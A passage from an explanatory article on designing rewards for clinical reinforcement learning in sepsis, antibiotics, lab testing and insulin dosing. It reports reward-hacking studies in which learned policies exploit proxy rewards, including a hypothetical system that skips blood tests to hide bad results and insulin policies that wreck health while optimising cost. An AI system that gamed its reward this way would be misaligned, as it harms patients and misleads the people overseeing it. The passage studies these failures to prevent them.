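Lee and Liu then trained policies with η at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy trained with the highest penalty ended with the most resistance and the lowest cure rate of the three, although it still beat random prescribing and two simple rules. It had almost stopped using the broad-spectrum drug, and Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections therefore cleared more slowly and had longer to spread.

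The model's growth and kill rates are further evidence that avoiding the broad-spectrum drug is a poor way to fight resistance in this ward. Resistant bacteria grow at a rate of 0.55 a day and die naturally at 0.10, so a drug must kill them at more than 0.45 a day to reduce them before crowding slows their growth. Only the broad-spectrum drug does so, at 0.50 a day, though its rate is half that in mild cases. The other two drugs kill them at 0.33 and 0.19 a day.

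A perfectly trained system would not have made this mistake. Let g be a policy's total resistance penalty before weighting and f the rest of its return. Suppose π is the best policy at weight w, and π′ is the best at a higher weight w′. Then

$$f(\pi) - w\,g(\pi) \ge f(\pi') - w\,g(\pi')$$
$$f(\pi') - w'g(\pi') \ge f(\pi) - w'g(\pi)$$

Adding the two lines gives (w′ − w)(g(π) − g(π′)) ≥ 0, so g(π′) cannot be larger than g(π). Either the training at 3.5 failed to find the best policy, or resistance on the last day changed differently from the penalty summed over the month. The study trained only one policy at each setting, so it can't show which.

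The weights in this reward are also hard to interpret because the terms they multiply differ in scale. For half of the simulated prescribers, the weights are nearly equal, at 1.9 for treatment success and 1.8 for resistance. But the treatment term includes an 80-point deduction for giving the broad-spectrum drug to a mildly ill patient, which becomes 152 points after weighting. With η at 0.4, the resistance penalty can never exceed about 15 points per patient per day. Lee and Liu warn against reading the weights as a ranking of importance.

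### Keeping the aims apart: when to order a blood test

A designer can postpone the choice of weights by having the system learn a separate action value for each aim. Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt (2018) did this for blood tests in *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units*. Tests guide treatment, but they cost money and cause discomfort, and frequent sampling can contribute to anaemia.

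They used 6,060 admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into one-hour steps, and learned one policy each for white blood cell count, lactate, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (another measure of kidney function). The state included the latest results, the time since each test, and a statistical model's forecasts of vital signs, test results and SOFA. The only actions were to order the test or not. An order could earn or lose reward in four ways:

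| Component | Reward for ordering a test |
|---|---|
| SOFA | +1 if the forecast score has risen by at least 2 points since the previous hour |
| Treatment | +1 for each type of treatment, such as antibiotics or dialysis, that follows in the next hour |
| Information | The gap between the forecast and the last result, above a minimum size |
| Cost | A deduction of almost 1 straight after the last test, shrinking to 0.37 after 6 hours and 0.02 after 24 |

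With several aims, there is usually no single best option. An option is **Pareto-optimal** if no alternative is better on one aim without being worse on another. This rules out options that are plainly inferior, but it seldom settles whether to order a test, because ordering usually provides information and always costs something. Cheng and colleagues therefore added a tolerance ε for each aim. The system orders a test only if, for every aim d,

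$$Q_d(s, \text{order}) + \varepsilon_d > Q_d(s, \text{wait})$$

Suppose ordering a lactate test is better on the first three aims than waiting, but worse by 0.4 on cost. The system waits if the cost tolerance is zero and orders the test if it is 0.5. Riachi and colleagues note that a designer can also give a critical aim a negative tolerance, so that ordering must beat waiting by some margin on that aim.

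Setting the tolerances still requires deciding how to weigh the aims against each other, which keeping the values separate had only postponed. Cheng and colleagues set the cost tolerance so that the system would recommend about as many tests as doctors had ordered in the training data. They therefore based the value of a test on current practice, although their study aimed to reduce unnecessary testing. They also added a rule that the system should order a test after any 24 hours without one.

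On 2,424 admissions held out for evaluation, the policy recommended 44% fewer white cell counts than doctors had ordered (12,358 instead of 22,172) and 27% fewer lactate tests. Each white cell count it recommended also provided, on average, about twice as much new information by the study's own measure. But when the policy recommended several tests in a row and the doctor ordered none in between, Cheng and colleagues counted only the first. They argued this was fair because the later recommendations assumed the doctor had ignored the first one. Since they had tuned the total number of recommendations to match doctors' orders, much of the reduction may come from this counting rule.

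#### A score that tests cannot change

Riachi and colleagues found a deeper flaw in the reward, which includes SOFA even though the system can only order tests. A blood test does not directly change organ failure. Treatment does, but the system does not control treatment. Doctors order more tests for the sickest patients, whose SOFA scores often stay high anyway. If the reward treats SOFA as an outcome of testing, the system learns to attribute the high scores to the tests and avoids ordering them for the patients who need close monitoring.

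Riachi and colleagues describe the SOFA term as a penalty for rising scores, but the formula that Cheng and colleagues printed gives credit for ordering a test when the score rises. That formula would cause the opposite error. Patients who get a test now tend to be sicker, so they tend to have more SOFA rises and more tests later, and the system would credit the first test with rewards that come from the severity of their illness. Under either version, SOFA belongs in the state, where it can help the system decide when a test is worthwhile. The hourly comparison is also a poor way to detect deterioration, since a patient whose score rises by one point an hour for six hours never triggers it.

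Riachi and colleagues had another reason to doubt the evaluation, which estimated that a policy ordering tests at random 1% of the time would gain more information than doctors, who ordered far more tests. They suspect that the error came from the model of doctors' behaviour, because doctors ordered no tests in most of the recorded hours.

#### Compromises that no weighting selects

Separate values do have one clear advantage over a weighted sum, which can miss some Pareto-optimal options altogether. Imagine three doses of a painkiller, scored from 0 to 10:

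| Dose | Pain relief | Alertness |
|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| None | 0 | 10 |

The medium dose is Pareto-optimal because each alternative is worse on one aim, but no choice of weights gives it the highest score. If pain relief has weight w and the other aim has weight 1 − w, the medium dose always scores 4. The high dose scores 10w and no dose scores 10(1 − w), so at least one of them always scores 5 or more.

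Many patients would prefer the medium dose to a coin toss between the other two, which would leave half of them in full pain and half barely conscious. The coin toss averages 5 on both aims, which is an argument for ignoring the medium dose, but no patient experiences that average. Shirali and colleagues used action pruning to remove treatments that were not selected under any of the random weights, and this method would discard the medium dose.

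### Aims that a reward cannot express

A reward that depends only on the current state and action cannot express every aim. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) considered three ways to describe what a designer wants: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of possible sequences of states and actions. They proved that each way can describe some aims that no such reward can express.

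The lifetime dose limit for doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug, shows why. Doxorubicin can permanently damage the heart, and the risk rises steeply with the total dose, so oncologists usually stop at around 450–550 mg per square metre of body surface. Suppose a patient can safely have one more course but not two, and her doctor has two chances to give it. Giving it once, on either occasion, or not at all is acceptable, but giving it on both occasions is not.

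To make the three acceptable plans equally good, the reward on each occasion must be the same with or without the drug. But then giving the drug twice, the unacceptable plan, earns the same total. Abel and colleagues use an abstract version of this example. They also point out that a reward can meet the weaker demand that every acceptable plan earn more than the unacceptable one. A small penalty for each course does this, but it also ranks no treatment above one course, which the designer never intended.

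#### When a larger state helps

Adding the running total of doxorubicin to the state fixes this problem. A patient close to the limit is then in a different state from one who has never had the drug, and the reward can penalise only the dose that crosses the limit.

Leaving past treatment out of the state can greatly change what a policy recommends. When Lu and colleagues removed the total fluid and vasopressor given so far, recommended vasopressor doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and fluids by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1, and the policy recommended some vasopressor at every time point. Lu and colleagues explain that patients who have already had a lot of treatment tend to do badly, and doctors are less likely to give them more. Without the treatment history, withholding further treatment therefore looks more harmful than it is.

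A designer can also express caution by enlarging the state. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give the example of preferring a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing. A patient might feel this way about years of life, but a reward of 1 per year favours the gamble, which averages 5.5. If the state counts the years lived, the designer can instead give a single reward at the end, such as the square root of the total. Five certain years are then worth 2.24, and the gamble is worth 1.66 on average.

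Adding detail to the states leaves less data for each one. Dividing each of the AI Clinician's 750 states into ten bands of past dosage would make 7,500 states, and the average number of recorded decisions for each state and treatment would fall from about 12 to about 1. Abel and colleagues give a similar reason for doubting that systems can learn well from rewards based on the full history. The hospital also needs to know that history, including any chemotherapy the patient had elsewhere.

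Adding more patient history does not help with an aim such as "use as little sedation as possible, provided that at least 95% of patients survive", because the 95% is a proportion of all patients and is not in any one patient's record. Skalse and Abate proved that a single reward can rank policies in the same way as an objective with several aims only if that objective is equivalent to a weighted sum. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes minimum thresholds, strict priorities (survival first, comfort only to break ties) and judging a policy by its worst result on any aim. The proof applies to ranking all policies, not to picking out the best one. A designer who already knows the ideal policy can always write a reward that makes it the best, but has no need to learn it.

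### Large penalties and hard constraints

A designer may try to prevent an action by attaching a large penalty to it. Suppose survival earns +100, death −100, and exceeding the doxorubicin limit −20. Survival earns 200 points more than death, so the system will exceed the limit whenever doing so raises the chance of survival by more than 10 percentage points. An oncologist might be willing to exceed the limit for a patient who would otherwise die of cancer, but not to give a drug to which the patient has a life-threatening allergy. Zhao argues that hard clinical exclusions should not be represented only as large negative rewards, because optimisation can violate them in exchange for other rewards.

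A very large penalty causes a different problem. With a penalty of −10,000, an estimated 0.1% risk of breaking the rule subtracts 10 points, the same as a 5-percentage-point drop in survival, so a small error in the estimated risk could rule out a good treatment. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, 2017) makes the same point about penalties in general, and adds that users have no natural unit for choosing their size. Doctors can't easily say whether the weight on low glucose should be 5 or 10, though they can discuss whether low glucose on 1% of days is acceptable.

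A hard constraint is simple when the forbidden thing is an action. The software removes doxorubicin from the list of options once the patient reaches the limit. Constraining an outcome is harder, because nobody knows in advance which insulin policies will cause low glucose. Thomas and colleagues therefore put the constraint on the learning algorithm:

$$\Pr\bigl(g(\text{new policy}) \le 0\bigr) \ge 1 - \delta$$

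Here g measures how much more low glucose the new policy causes than the current one, and δ is the small probability of error the user will accept. If the data can't support a change within this error limit, the algorithm keeps the current policy.

They tested this on a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. A standard algorithm often proposed policies that caused more low glucose, even though its reward penalised low glucose. The constrained algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and it found safe improvements with three to six months of data. The size of the penalty can't explain all of the standard algorithm's failures, because an algorithm with little data can misestimate a policy's performance under any reward.

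The guarantee covers only the average amount of low glucose, and only in comparison with the current policy. Zhao notes that limits on averages may not be enough when a rare violation is severe, and recommends limiting individual actions and giving clinicians authority to intervene. Constraints also contain value judgments. A 95% survival threshold rules out a policy with 94.9% survival, however comfortable its patients are, and does not favor 99% survival over 95%.

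### Who should choose

Engineers often end up choosing the weights. Lee and Liu call their parameter values heuristic starting points, and Raghu and colleagues tried several constants for SOFA and lactate before settling on one set. Zhao wants studies to document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules must never be broken.

When a trade-off affects only the patient, the patient has the best claim to choose. Sharma and colleagues point out that preferences differ between patients and change over time. Someone starting cancer treatment may accept severe side effects for a better chance of a cure, and the same person in palliative care may care mostly about comfort. How the body responds to a drug does not depend on these preferences, so Sharma and colleagues learn one model of how patients respond, designed to work across a range of weights, and recompute the treatment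 plan when the weights change. They ask experts only for the limits of a reasonable range of weights, because experts can rarely give exact values.

A range of weights is often enough to choose a treatment. In the cancer example, every weight on tumour control from 0.7 to 0.9 leads to the intensive treatment, so nobody needs to settle on an exact number. A range from 0.5 to 0.8 includes two-thirds, where the treatments tie, so the doctor should ask the patient. She doesn't have to name a weight, because the doctor can describe life on each treatment and her choice will show whether her weight is above or below two-thirds. Many patients in intensive care are sedated, so the doctor may have to rely on relatives or the patient's earlier written wishes.

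Patients should not set every weight. A patient who chose the penalty for antibiotic resistance could reasonably set it to zero, because most of the harm falls on people who catch the resistant bacteria later. A patient could just as reasonably ignore the cost of treatment when an insurer pays, or the use of a bed that another patient needs. A hospital or public health authority has to choose these weights and should publish them, because patients can't infer them from the recommendations.

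## Why medical knowledge does not rule out a wrong reward

Suppose that everyone agrees on the aim of treatment, and that an experienced intensive-care doctor writes the reward. Riachi and colleagues argue that the reward could still be wrong. Their argument has four steps:

1. A designer has to translate an aim, such as the patient's recovery, into a function of state and action.
2. The designer understands the aim when someone states it in words or demonstrates it.
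3. What a system learns to do depends on the reward together with how patients respond to treatment, how the designers describe states, what the records contain and which algorithm does the learning.
4. A designer who understands the aim and reads the reward therefore cannot always tell what a system trained on it will do.

Most of the argument rests on the third step. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the return in a form that makes this step precise:

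$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a)$$

R(s, a) is the reward. The other factor, μ, is the **occupancy measure**, the share of time that patients spend in state s receiving action a under the policy π, with later steps counting for less. A doctor can read every line of R, but μ depends on how patients' bodies respond to the policy's doses. In the earlier example of the woman with cold fingers, a point for every step with a blood pressure of at least 65 looked harmless as written. The harm came through μ, because the dose that made those steps more common also cut off her circulation.

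A doctor would have to know the results of every dosing strategy to predict μ for every policy, and a doctor who knew those results would not need the system. Researchers use reinforcement learning because they don't know which doses work best, and for the same reason they can't foresee which doses a reward will favour.

The argument does not establish how often medical experts get a reward wrong, and one of the paper's main examples is a racing game in which a program learned to circle and collect points without finishing the race. The argument also covers two different failures. In the first, the reward is wrong because the policy that maximises it harms patients. In the second, the reward is right but the algorithm fails to find the policy that maximises it, so rewriting the reward may not help. The best-known failure in sepsis shows how easy it is to confuse the two.

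### Too little treatment for the sickest

Raghu and colleagues trained a sepsis system on their reward with SOFA and lactate terms, and it recommended lower doses of fluids and vasopressors for severely ill patients. They thought this happened because the data included few severe cases. Riachi and colleagues also blame the reward. The sickest patients have high SOFA scores and get the most treatment, so a reward that penalises high scores links aggressive treatment with low reward. The system can't learn that withholding treatment would be worse, because the records contain no cases in which such patients went untreated.

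Riachi and colleagues credit this explanation to Gottesman and colleagues, who described something different and whose reward depended only on survival, with no SOFA term. The policies Gottesman and colleagues learned from the records of 19,275 patients still tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores. They attributed this to missing data. Nearly all of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died, so the algorithm estimated that treatments doctors rarely or never tried might be better.

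Suppose that 1,000 patients in the sickest state all received high doses and 55% of them died. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, high doses have a value of −10, ignoring discounting. If the algorithm starts every action value at zero and updates only the values of actions that appear in the data, withholding treatment keeps its value of 0. Because 0 is higher than −10, the policy withholds treatment from the sickest patients.

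Adding 100 to both outcomes makes survival earn 200 and death earn 0. Every policy's true return rises by 100, so the aim is unchanged. But high doses are now worth 90 and no treatment is still worth 0, so the policy treats the patient. A doctor would have no medical reason to prefer either reward.

A neural network would estimate the value of untried treatments by extrapolating from other patients, most of whom survived, rather than setting it to exactly zero. This could make leaving a patient untreated look even better. Riachi and colleagues cite experiments by Fujimoto and colleagues in which this kind of learning overestimated the value of untried actions even when the records came from an optimal policy.

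The SOFA term probably had a smaller effect. In Raghu's formula, it penalises rises in the score and, very slightly, scores that stay the same, rather than high scores as such. It could still discourage vasopressors, which add points to the score. But the 0.375 reward that a system can get by stopping norepinephrine is worth only as much as a 1.25-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival, and a 0.2 mmol/L rise in lactate would cancel it.

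The two causes need different remedies, because more records would not correct the SOFA term and a better reward would not supply the missing records. To find out which cause affects a particular system, researchers could retrain it twice on the same patients, once with survival as the only reward and once with the original reward but only the treatments that doctors often gave. If undertreatment persists with the survival reward, the SOFA term can't be the whole cause. If it disappears when rare treatments are excluded, missing data is the likely cause. Raghu and colleagues later used a similar reward but kept the learned policy close to the doctors' decisions, which addresses the missing data but not the SOFA term.

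### Too much intubation

Gottesman and colleagues found the opposite error in a system they trained only to decide when to intubate, which means putting a tube into the windpipe so that a ventilator can breathe for the patient. The system recommended intubation noticeably more often than doctors did. The researchers explain that it learned to recognise patients who needed more care and took the only action available. When they retrained it with fluids and vasopressors as further options, the overuse disappeared.

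Their explanation may be incomplete, because the patients in the records received fluids and vasopressors whether or not the system could choose them. Doctors probably gave more of these treatments to the patients they intubated, so the system may have attributed the treatments' benefits to intubation. On either explanation, the list of actions caused the problem, and a doctor could miss it when reviewing a reward for survival, which doesn't mention intubation. Nearly all the clinical systems described so far control only one or two treatments, so the same error could easily occur in them.

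### Not ordering the test

Riachi and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a system that avoids blood tests. The designer wants to base the reward on the patient's actual condition but can only base it on the recorded condition. If the system controls what goes into the record, it can raise its reward by keeping bad results out.

Suppose a system gets +15 for survival and −15 for death, and loses 2 points for each four-hour step in which the latest recorded lactate is above 4. A patient's last result was normal, and there is a 30% chance that her lactate has since risen above 4. If a test reveals the rise, it will take six steps to bring the level down, at a total cost of 12 points, but earlier treatment will raise her chance of survival from 60% to 70%. Ignoring discounting, ordering the test changes the expected return by

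- lactate penalty: −0.3 × 12 = −3.6
- better survival: 0.3 × 0.1 × 30 = +0.9

The system receives more reward by not ordering the test, even though ordering it would save three lives for every 100 such patients. Each part of this reward is medically reasonable, since high lactate is a bad sign and survival matters more than any single lactate reading.

Learning algorithms exploit this kind of fault when they can. Laidlaw and colleagues used a toy world in which a robot waters tomatoes and can also stand in a sprinkler, from where every tomato appears watered. A policy rewarded for how the tomatoes looked scored 2.35 on actual watering, compared with 5.86 for a mediocre baseline policy and 8.54 for one trained on actual watering. The designers of that world put the fault there on purpose, though, and the sepsis systems described above don't choose tests. The laboratory-test system did choose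 tests, but the flaw in its reward was that it included SOFA, which tests can't change.

### Simulated diabetes, where the true aim is known

Researchers can't use hospital records to measure how far a learned policy strays from what patients need, because nobody has written down that need as a number. In a simulator, they can train the policy on a **proxy reward** and score it on a **true reward**, which they write to stand for what the designer wants. Several groups have done this with a simulator of type 1 diabetes that extends one approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and chooses the next dose.

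In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained neural networks of different sizes on a proxy reward that most doctors would accept, an established measure of the risk from unhealthy glucose levels. The true reward was the expected cost of treatment, from the point of view of a patient with little money. The larger networks achieved lower risk but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall, even after counting the savings from the emergency visits it prevented.

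They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32. At those prices, 10 extra units a day cost about $1,170 a year, so the extra insulin pays for itself only if it prevents nearly one visit a year. A designer can't tell from medical knowledge alone that a patient can't afford this. Her inability to pay also matters for her health, since some patients ration insulin because of its price, and a plan she can't afford won't keep her risk low.

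Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the roles. Their proxy was cost and their true reward was a standard measure of health risk. For comparison, they trained a base policy to imitate a conventional insulin controller. Scores closer to zero mean less risk:

| Policy | True return (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Trained on health risk itself | −43.4 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for departing from the base policy's states and doses | −47.6 |
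| Base policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost, with a penalty for departing from the base policy's doses in each state | −74.8 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |

The policy trained on cost alone was more than eight times as bad for health as the base policy. Yet under the base policy, the rewards for cost and health risk were positively correlated. The correlation broke down once the new policy took patients into states that the controller had rarely let them reach. Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as this kind of failure, in which a policy optimised for a correlated proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

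Checking doses one at a time may not catch such a policy, as the fourth row of the table shows. A policy can give only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, and the shortfall builds up until glucose is far outside the healthy range. A doctor could find each recommendation reasonable on its own. Penalising unusual states as well as unusual doses worked much better than penalising unusual doses alone, because it took the effects of the doses into account.

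The results also depended on the size of the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues tried seven sizes for the method in the second row, and only three beat the base policy. The smallest penalty gave −164.0 and the largest −113.3. The result for the largest is odd because a policy that can hardly depart from the base policy should perform about as well, so the training itself must have introduced errors. They chose the best size using the true reward, which a hospital could not do.

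#### How much a correlation guarantees

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, asked how bad things could get if the designer knows only how strongly the proxy correlates with the true reward. They considered every true reward with a given correlation r and found the one that makes a policy look worst. Measured in standard deviations under the base policy, the policy's true improvement is at least

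$$r\,p - \sqrt{1 - r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - p^2}$$

where p is the improvement in proxy reward and χ² measures how far the new policy's states and actions differ from the base policy's. Suppose a policy spends all its time in situations that made up a third of the base policy's time, so that each is three times as common as before. Then χ² is 2. If p is 1, a correlation of 0.9 guarantees a true improvement of at least 0.9 − 0.44 = 0.46. At a correlation of 0.3, the worst case is a loss of 0.65, and the guarantee disappears at any correlation below about 0.71.

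The formula requires r, which a designer cannot measure without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried several values and chose 0.9 for the diabetes simulator, again with cost as the proxy and health risk as the true reward. Across their test problems, policies trained against the worst case did better there than policies trained with Laidlaw's method, and earned similar true rewards.

They also developed a version that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, but did not use it for diabetes. The simulator offers several measures of health, and they found it hard to choose a combination "without prior knowledge of clinical intent", which a clinician could supply.

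#### Repairing a reward by comparing patients

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, started with the same faulty reward for low cost and tried to correct it. Their method adds a correction g to the proxy:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The method trains a policy on the current reward, then compares stretches of that policy's treatment with stretches from a reference policy, each lasting nearly a week. A judge picks the better stretch in each pair. Where the proxy reward ranked a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward for the worse stretch and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. It then trains a new policy and repeats the process. In the diabetes simulator, each round uses 1,521 comparisons.

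The repaired reward produced a policy that was better for health than the reference policy. The method also significantly beat each alternative, including learning a reward from scratch and adding a correction in the usual way, in at least one round. However, when the researchers trained new policies on the repaired reward for much longer than during the repair, performance in the diabetes simulator eventually deteriorated. A doctor who approved the reward after seeing the first policy would have had no warning of this decline.

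The judge in these experiments was a formula that chose according to the true reward, with some random error. The study therefore shows that good judgments can repair a bad reward, but it did not test whether clinicians' judgments would be good enough. Clinicians would disagree with one another and might overlook slow damage.

### Would anyone reward cheap insulin?

One could fairly object that no clinician would train an insulin system to save money. Researchers chose cost because they wanted a proxy that fails, and Laidlaw and colleagues tuned their training settings to make sure it did, so these experiments can't show how often a reward written by doctors would fail. The objection applies less to Pan's version, whose proxy was the patient's health risk.

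Health services have used cost as a stand-in for health. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra help with complex conditions. Its designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict each patient's medical costs over the coming year. This seems sensible because sick people usually cost more to treat.

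But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had less access to care. The program therefore gave them lower scores than their health warranted. Among patients with scores high enough for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they worked with the manufacturer to predict a combination of health and cost instead, the bias fell by 84%.

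The program predicted costs and did not learn a treatment policy, so it could not have manipulated costs to earn reward. The error lay entirely in the choice of target. The program also used cost in the opposite direction, since high costs led to more care. The case still answers the objection, because people who knew health care well used cost as a measure of need. The program remained in wide use until outside researchers compared its scores with patients' actual health.

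### How close a proxy has to be

A reward written by a careful expert can be very close to the true aim and still differ from it in a way that matters, as Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) proved in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a pair of rewards **hackable** if changing from one policy to another can raise the return under one reward while lowering it under the other. They proved that every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies in the same way or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same return.

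The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, and the same patients and discount factor for both rewards. It also assumes that the policies considered include an open set, which means roughly that the designer can adjust the probabilities of treatments by any small amount in any direction. The set of all randomized policies meets this condition.

The occupancy formula explains why the theorem holds. The return is a sum of rewards weighted by μ, so each reward acts like an arrow pointing towards the changes in μ that raise the return fastest. Remove from each reward whatever gives every policy the same return, and scale both arrows to length 1. Call them u for the proxy and v for the true reward. If they point in different directions, then u · v is less than 1. Now change the policy slightly so that μ moves in the direction u − v. The two returns change in proportion to

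$$u \cdot (u - v) = 1 - u \cdot v > 0, \qquad v \cdot (u - v) = u \cdot v - 1 < 0$$

The proxy return rises while the true return falls, even if u · v is 0.99, although the changes are then small. Potential-based shaping avoids this problem because it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

Almost any reward that a doctor could write is hackable in this sense, so the theorem can't separate dangerous rewards from harmless ones. The two policies that a proxy ranks wrongly might both be terrible ones that no algorithm would choose, or good ones that differ by a trivial amount. The best policy under the proxy might also be the best under the true reward. Laidlaw's definition is more useful to a hospital because it depends on whether the policy that maximises the proxy does worse than current practice.

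The theorem also doesn't cover a finite list of policies. Suppose a hospital is choosing between three fixed protocols with true values of 90, 80 and 60. A proxy that scores them 3, 2 and 2 is not hackable, because it never ranks a worse protocol above a better one, even though it gives the last two the same score. An expert can check three protocols one at a time. Tables like the AI Clinician's also form a finite list, because each contains one fixed recommendation per state, so they are formally outside the theorem too. But with up to 25 options in each of 750 states, there are too many possible tables for anyone to check.

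### How reinforcement-learning experts write rewards

Hospitals that combine medical knowledge with knowledge of reinforcement learning may still choose a wrong reward. In a survey reported in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023), 92% of reinforcement learning practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error, and 89% thought the result was suboptimal.

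Booth and colleagues ran experiments with a simple task in which an agent moves around a small grid with food in one place and water in another. The agent should eat as often as possible, but it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. They first compared many rewards across different learning algorithms and settings, and found that a reward could work well with one algorithm and badly with another. They then watched experts design rewards for the task, and some of those rewards suited only the algorithm the expert had used for testing.

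The same could happen in medicine. Lin and colleagues reused Raghu's constants for SOFA and lactate with a different learning algorithm, but nothing in the patients' physiology guaranteed that the constants would suit both algorithms.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts usually scored each situation by how good it seemed on its own, although the agent maximises its total reward over time. Suppose a designer gives the agent 1 point for each step when it is neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 0 otherwise. This ranking looks right, but it can favour an agent that never eats. An agent that travels between food and water might be fully satisfied 20% of the time, hungry but not thirsty another 20%, and thirsty for the rest, which averages 0.3 points per step. An agent that always stays at the water, and so goes hungry, averages 0.5.

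These experts understood that the system would add up the rewards, and their task was far simpler than treating sepsis. Doctors may be even more likely to score situations one at a time, because clinical scores such as SOFA work that way.

### What medical knowledge does prevent

Medical knowledge rules out many bad rewards before anyone trains a system. By reading the reward, a doctor can reject a measure that has already proved misleading in drug trials, notice that SOFA adds points for norepinephrine, or point out that a lack of new blood tests doesn't mean a ventilated patient is improving.

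Medical knowledge is also essential for deciding what the state should contain. Gottesman and colleagues explain that no statistical test can show whether the records include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, so someone who knows the disease has to judge that. They recommend asking clinicians whether the description of the patient seems adequate for making the decision.

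Some ways of using medical knowledge are safer than others. An error in a doctor's estimate of the risk of death can change which policy is best if the estimate is used as an ordinary bonus, but not if it is used as the potential in potential-based shaping. Doctors' past decisions can also limit the damage from a bad reward function. In Laidlaw's experiment, the base policy imitated a controller that specialists had tuned. Optimizing a reward for low cost was disastrous for health on its own, but gave fairly good results when the new policy had to stay close to the base policy's states and doses.

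Doctors often find it easier to recognise a bad policy than to predict one from the reward. Gottesman and colleagues could see that minimal treatment for the sickest patients made little clinical sense, although nothing in the reward indicated that the policy would recommend it. This is the reason to have clinicians review simulated patient courses as well as the reward.

Even a wrong reward can contain useful knowledge. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested their repair method on the tomato-watering task. The method successfully repaired the faulty reward that people had designed, but when it started from a random reward, it could not get close to the best performance.

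## Learning the reward from clinicians' decisions, judgments and notes

Doctors who can't write a good reward function still choose treatments, can tell which of two patients did better, and write notes about how treatment went. Researchers have tried to learn rewards from all three, and more recently have asked language models to write the reward function.

### Inferring a reward from decisions

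**Inverse reinforcement learning** reverses the usual order. It takes decisions that people have already made, assumes they were acting well, and looks for a reward that would explain their choices. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. Most methods work in a loop:

1. Guess a reward.
2. Find the policy that maximises it.
3. Compare this policy with what the doctors did.
4. Adjust the reward to improve the match, and repeat.

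Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to two decisions in intensive care, when to take a patient off a ventilator and how much of the sedative propofol to give. They used 707 admissions from MIMIC-III, divided into ten-minute steps. The eight actions combined ventilator on or off with four levels of propofol. They fixed the reward's seven components using a hospital's guidelines for removing the breathing tube, and learned only the weights from the records. Equal weights would be about 0.14 each.

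| Weight | Component | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | Heart rate, breathing rate and blood pH in a stable range | 0.26 |
| C₂ | Penalty for sharp changes in these measures | 0.06 |
| C₃ | Coming off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| C₄ | Staying off it | 0.12 |
| C₅ | Penalty for being off it with oxygen measures out of range | 0.08 |
| C₆ | Each further step on it | 0.28 |
| C₇ | Penalty for going back on it | 0.02 |

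Their first method compared the average total of each component under the learned policy and under the doctors. It never settled on an answer, because the totals depended heavily on how long patients stayed. They then switched to a Bayesian method, which works out how probable each set of weights is, given the doctors' decisions. It assumes that doctors usually, but not always, choose the action with the highest value:

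$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q(s,b)}}$$

The constant α sets how reliably they do so. Suppose α is 1, and one set of weights assigns a value of 2 to removing the tube and 1 to leaving it in. The formula then predicts that a doctor will remove the tube 73% of the time. Another set gives both actions the same value, so the formula predicts 50%. If the doctor did remove the tube, the first set explains the decision better.

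Multiplying such probabilities over all the recorded decisions gives a score for each set of weights. The algorithm starts with one set and tries a neighbouring one. It always moves if the neighbour's score is higher. If the score is lower, it moves with a probability equal to the lower score divided by the higher one (here 0.50 ÷ 0.73, or 68%). Over many moves, it spends most of its time near weights that explain the decisions well.

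### Different weights, almost the same decisions

Yu and colleagues compared the learned weights with equal weights and three sets of random weights on 141 held-out admissions, measuring how often each policy chose the same action as the doctors.

| Weights | Ventilation | Sedation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 99.7% | 54.2% | 53.9% |
| Equal | 99.6% | 53.9% | 53.5% |
| Three random sets | 35–46% | 39–54% | 14–24% |

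The learned reward gives C₆ twice as much weight as an equally weighted reward does, and C₇ only a seventh as much, but the two rewards match the doctors' decisions almost equally well. The results therefore don't support Yu and colleagues' conclusion that doctors give priority to stable vital signs and to avoiding extra hours on the ventilator. The random sets of weights did poorly, so the decisions rule out some weights, but very different weights remain possible.

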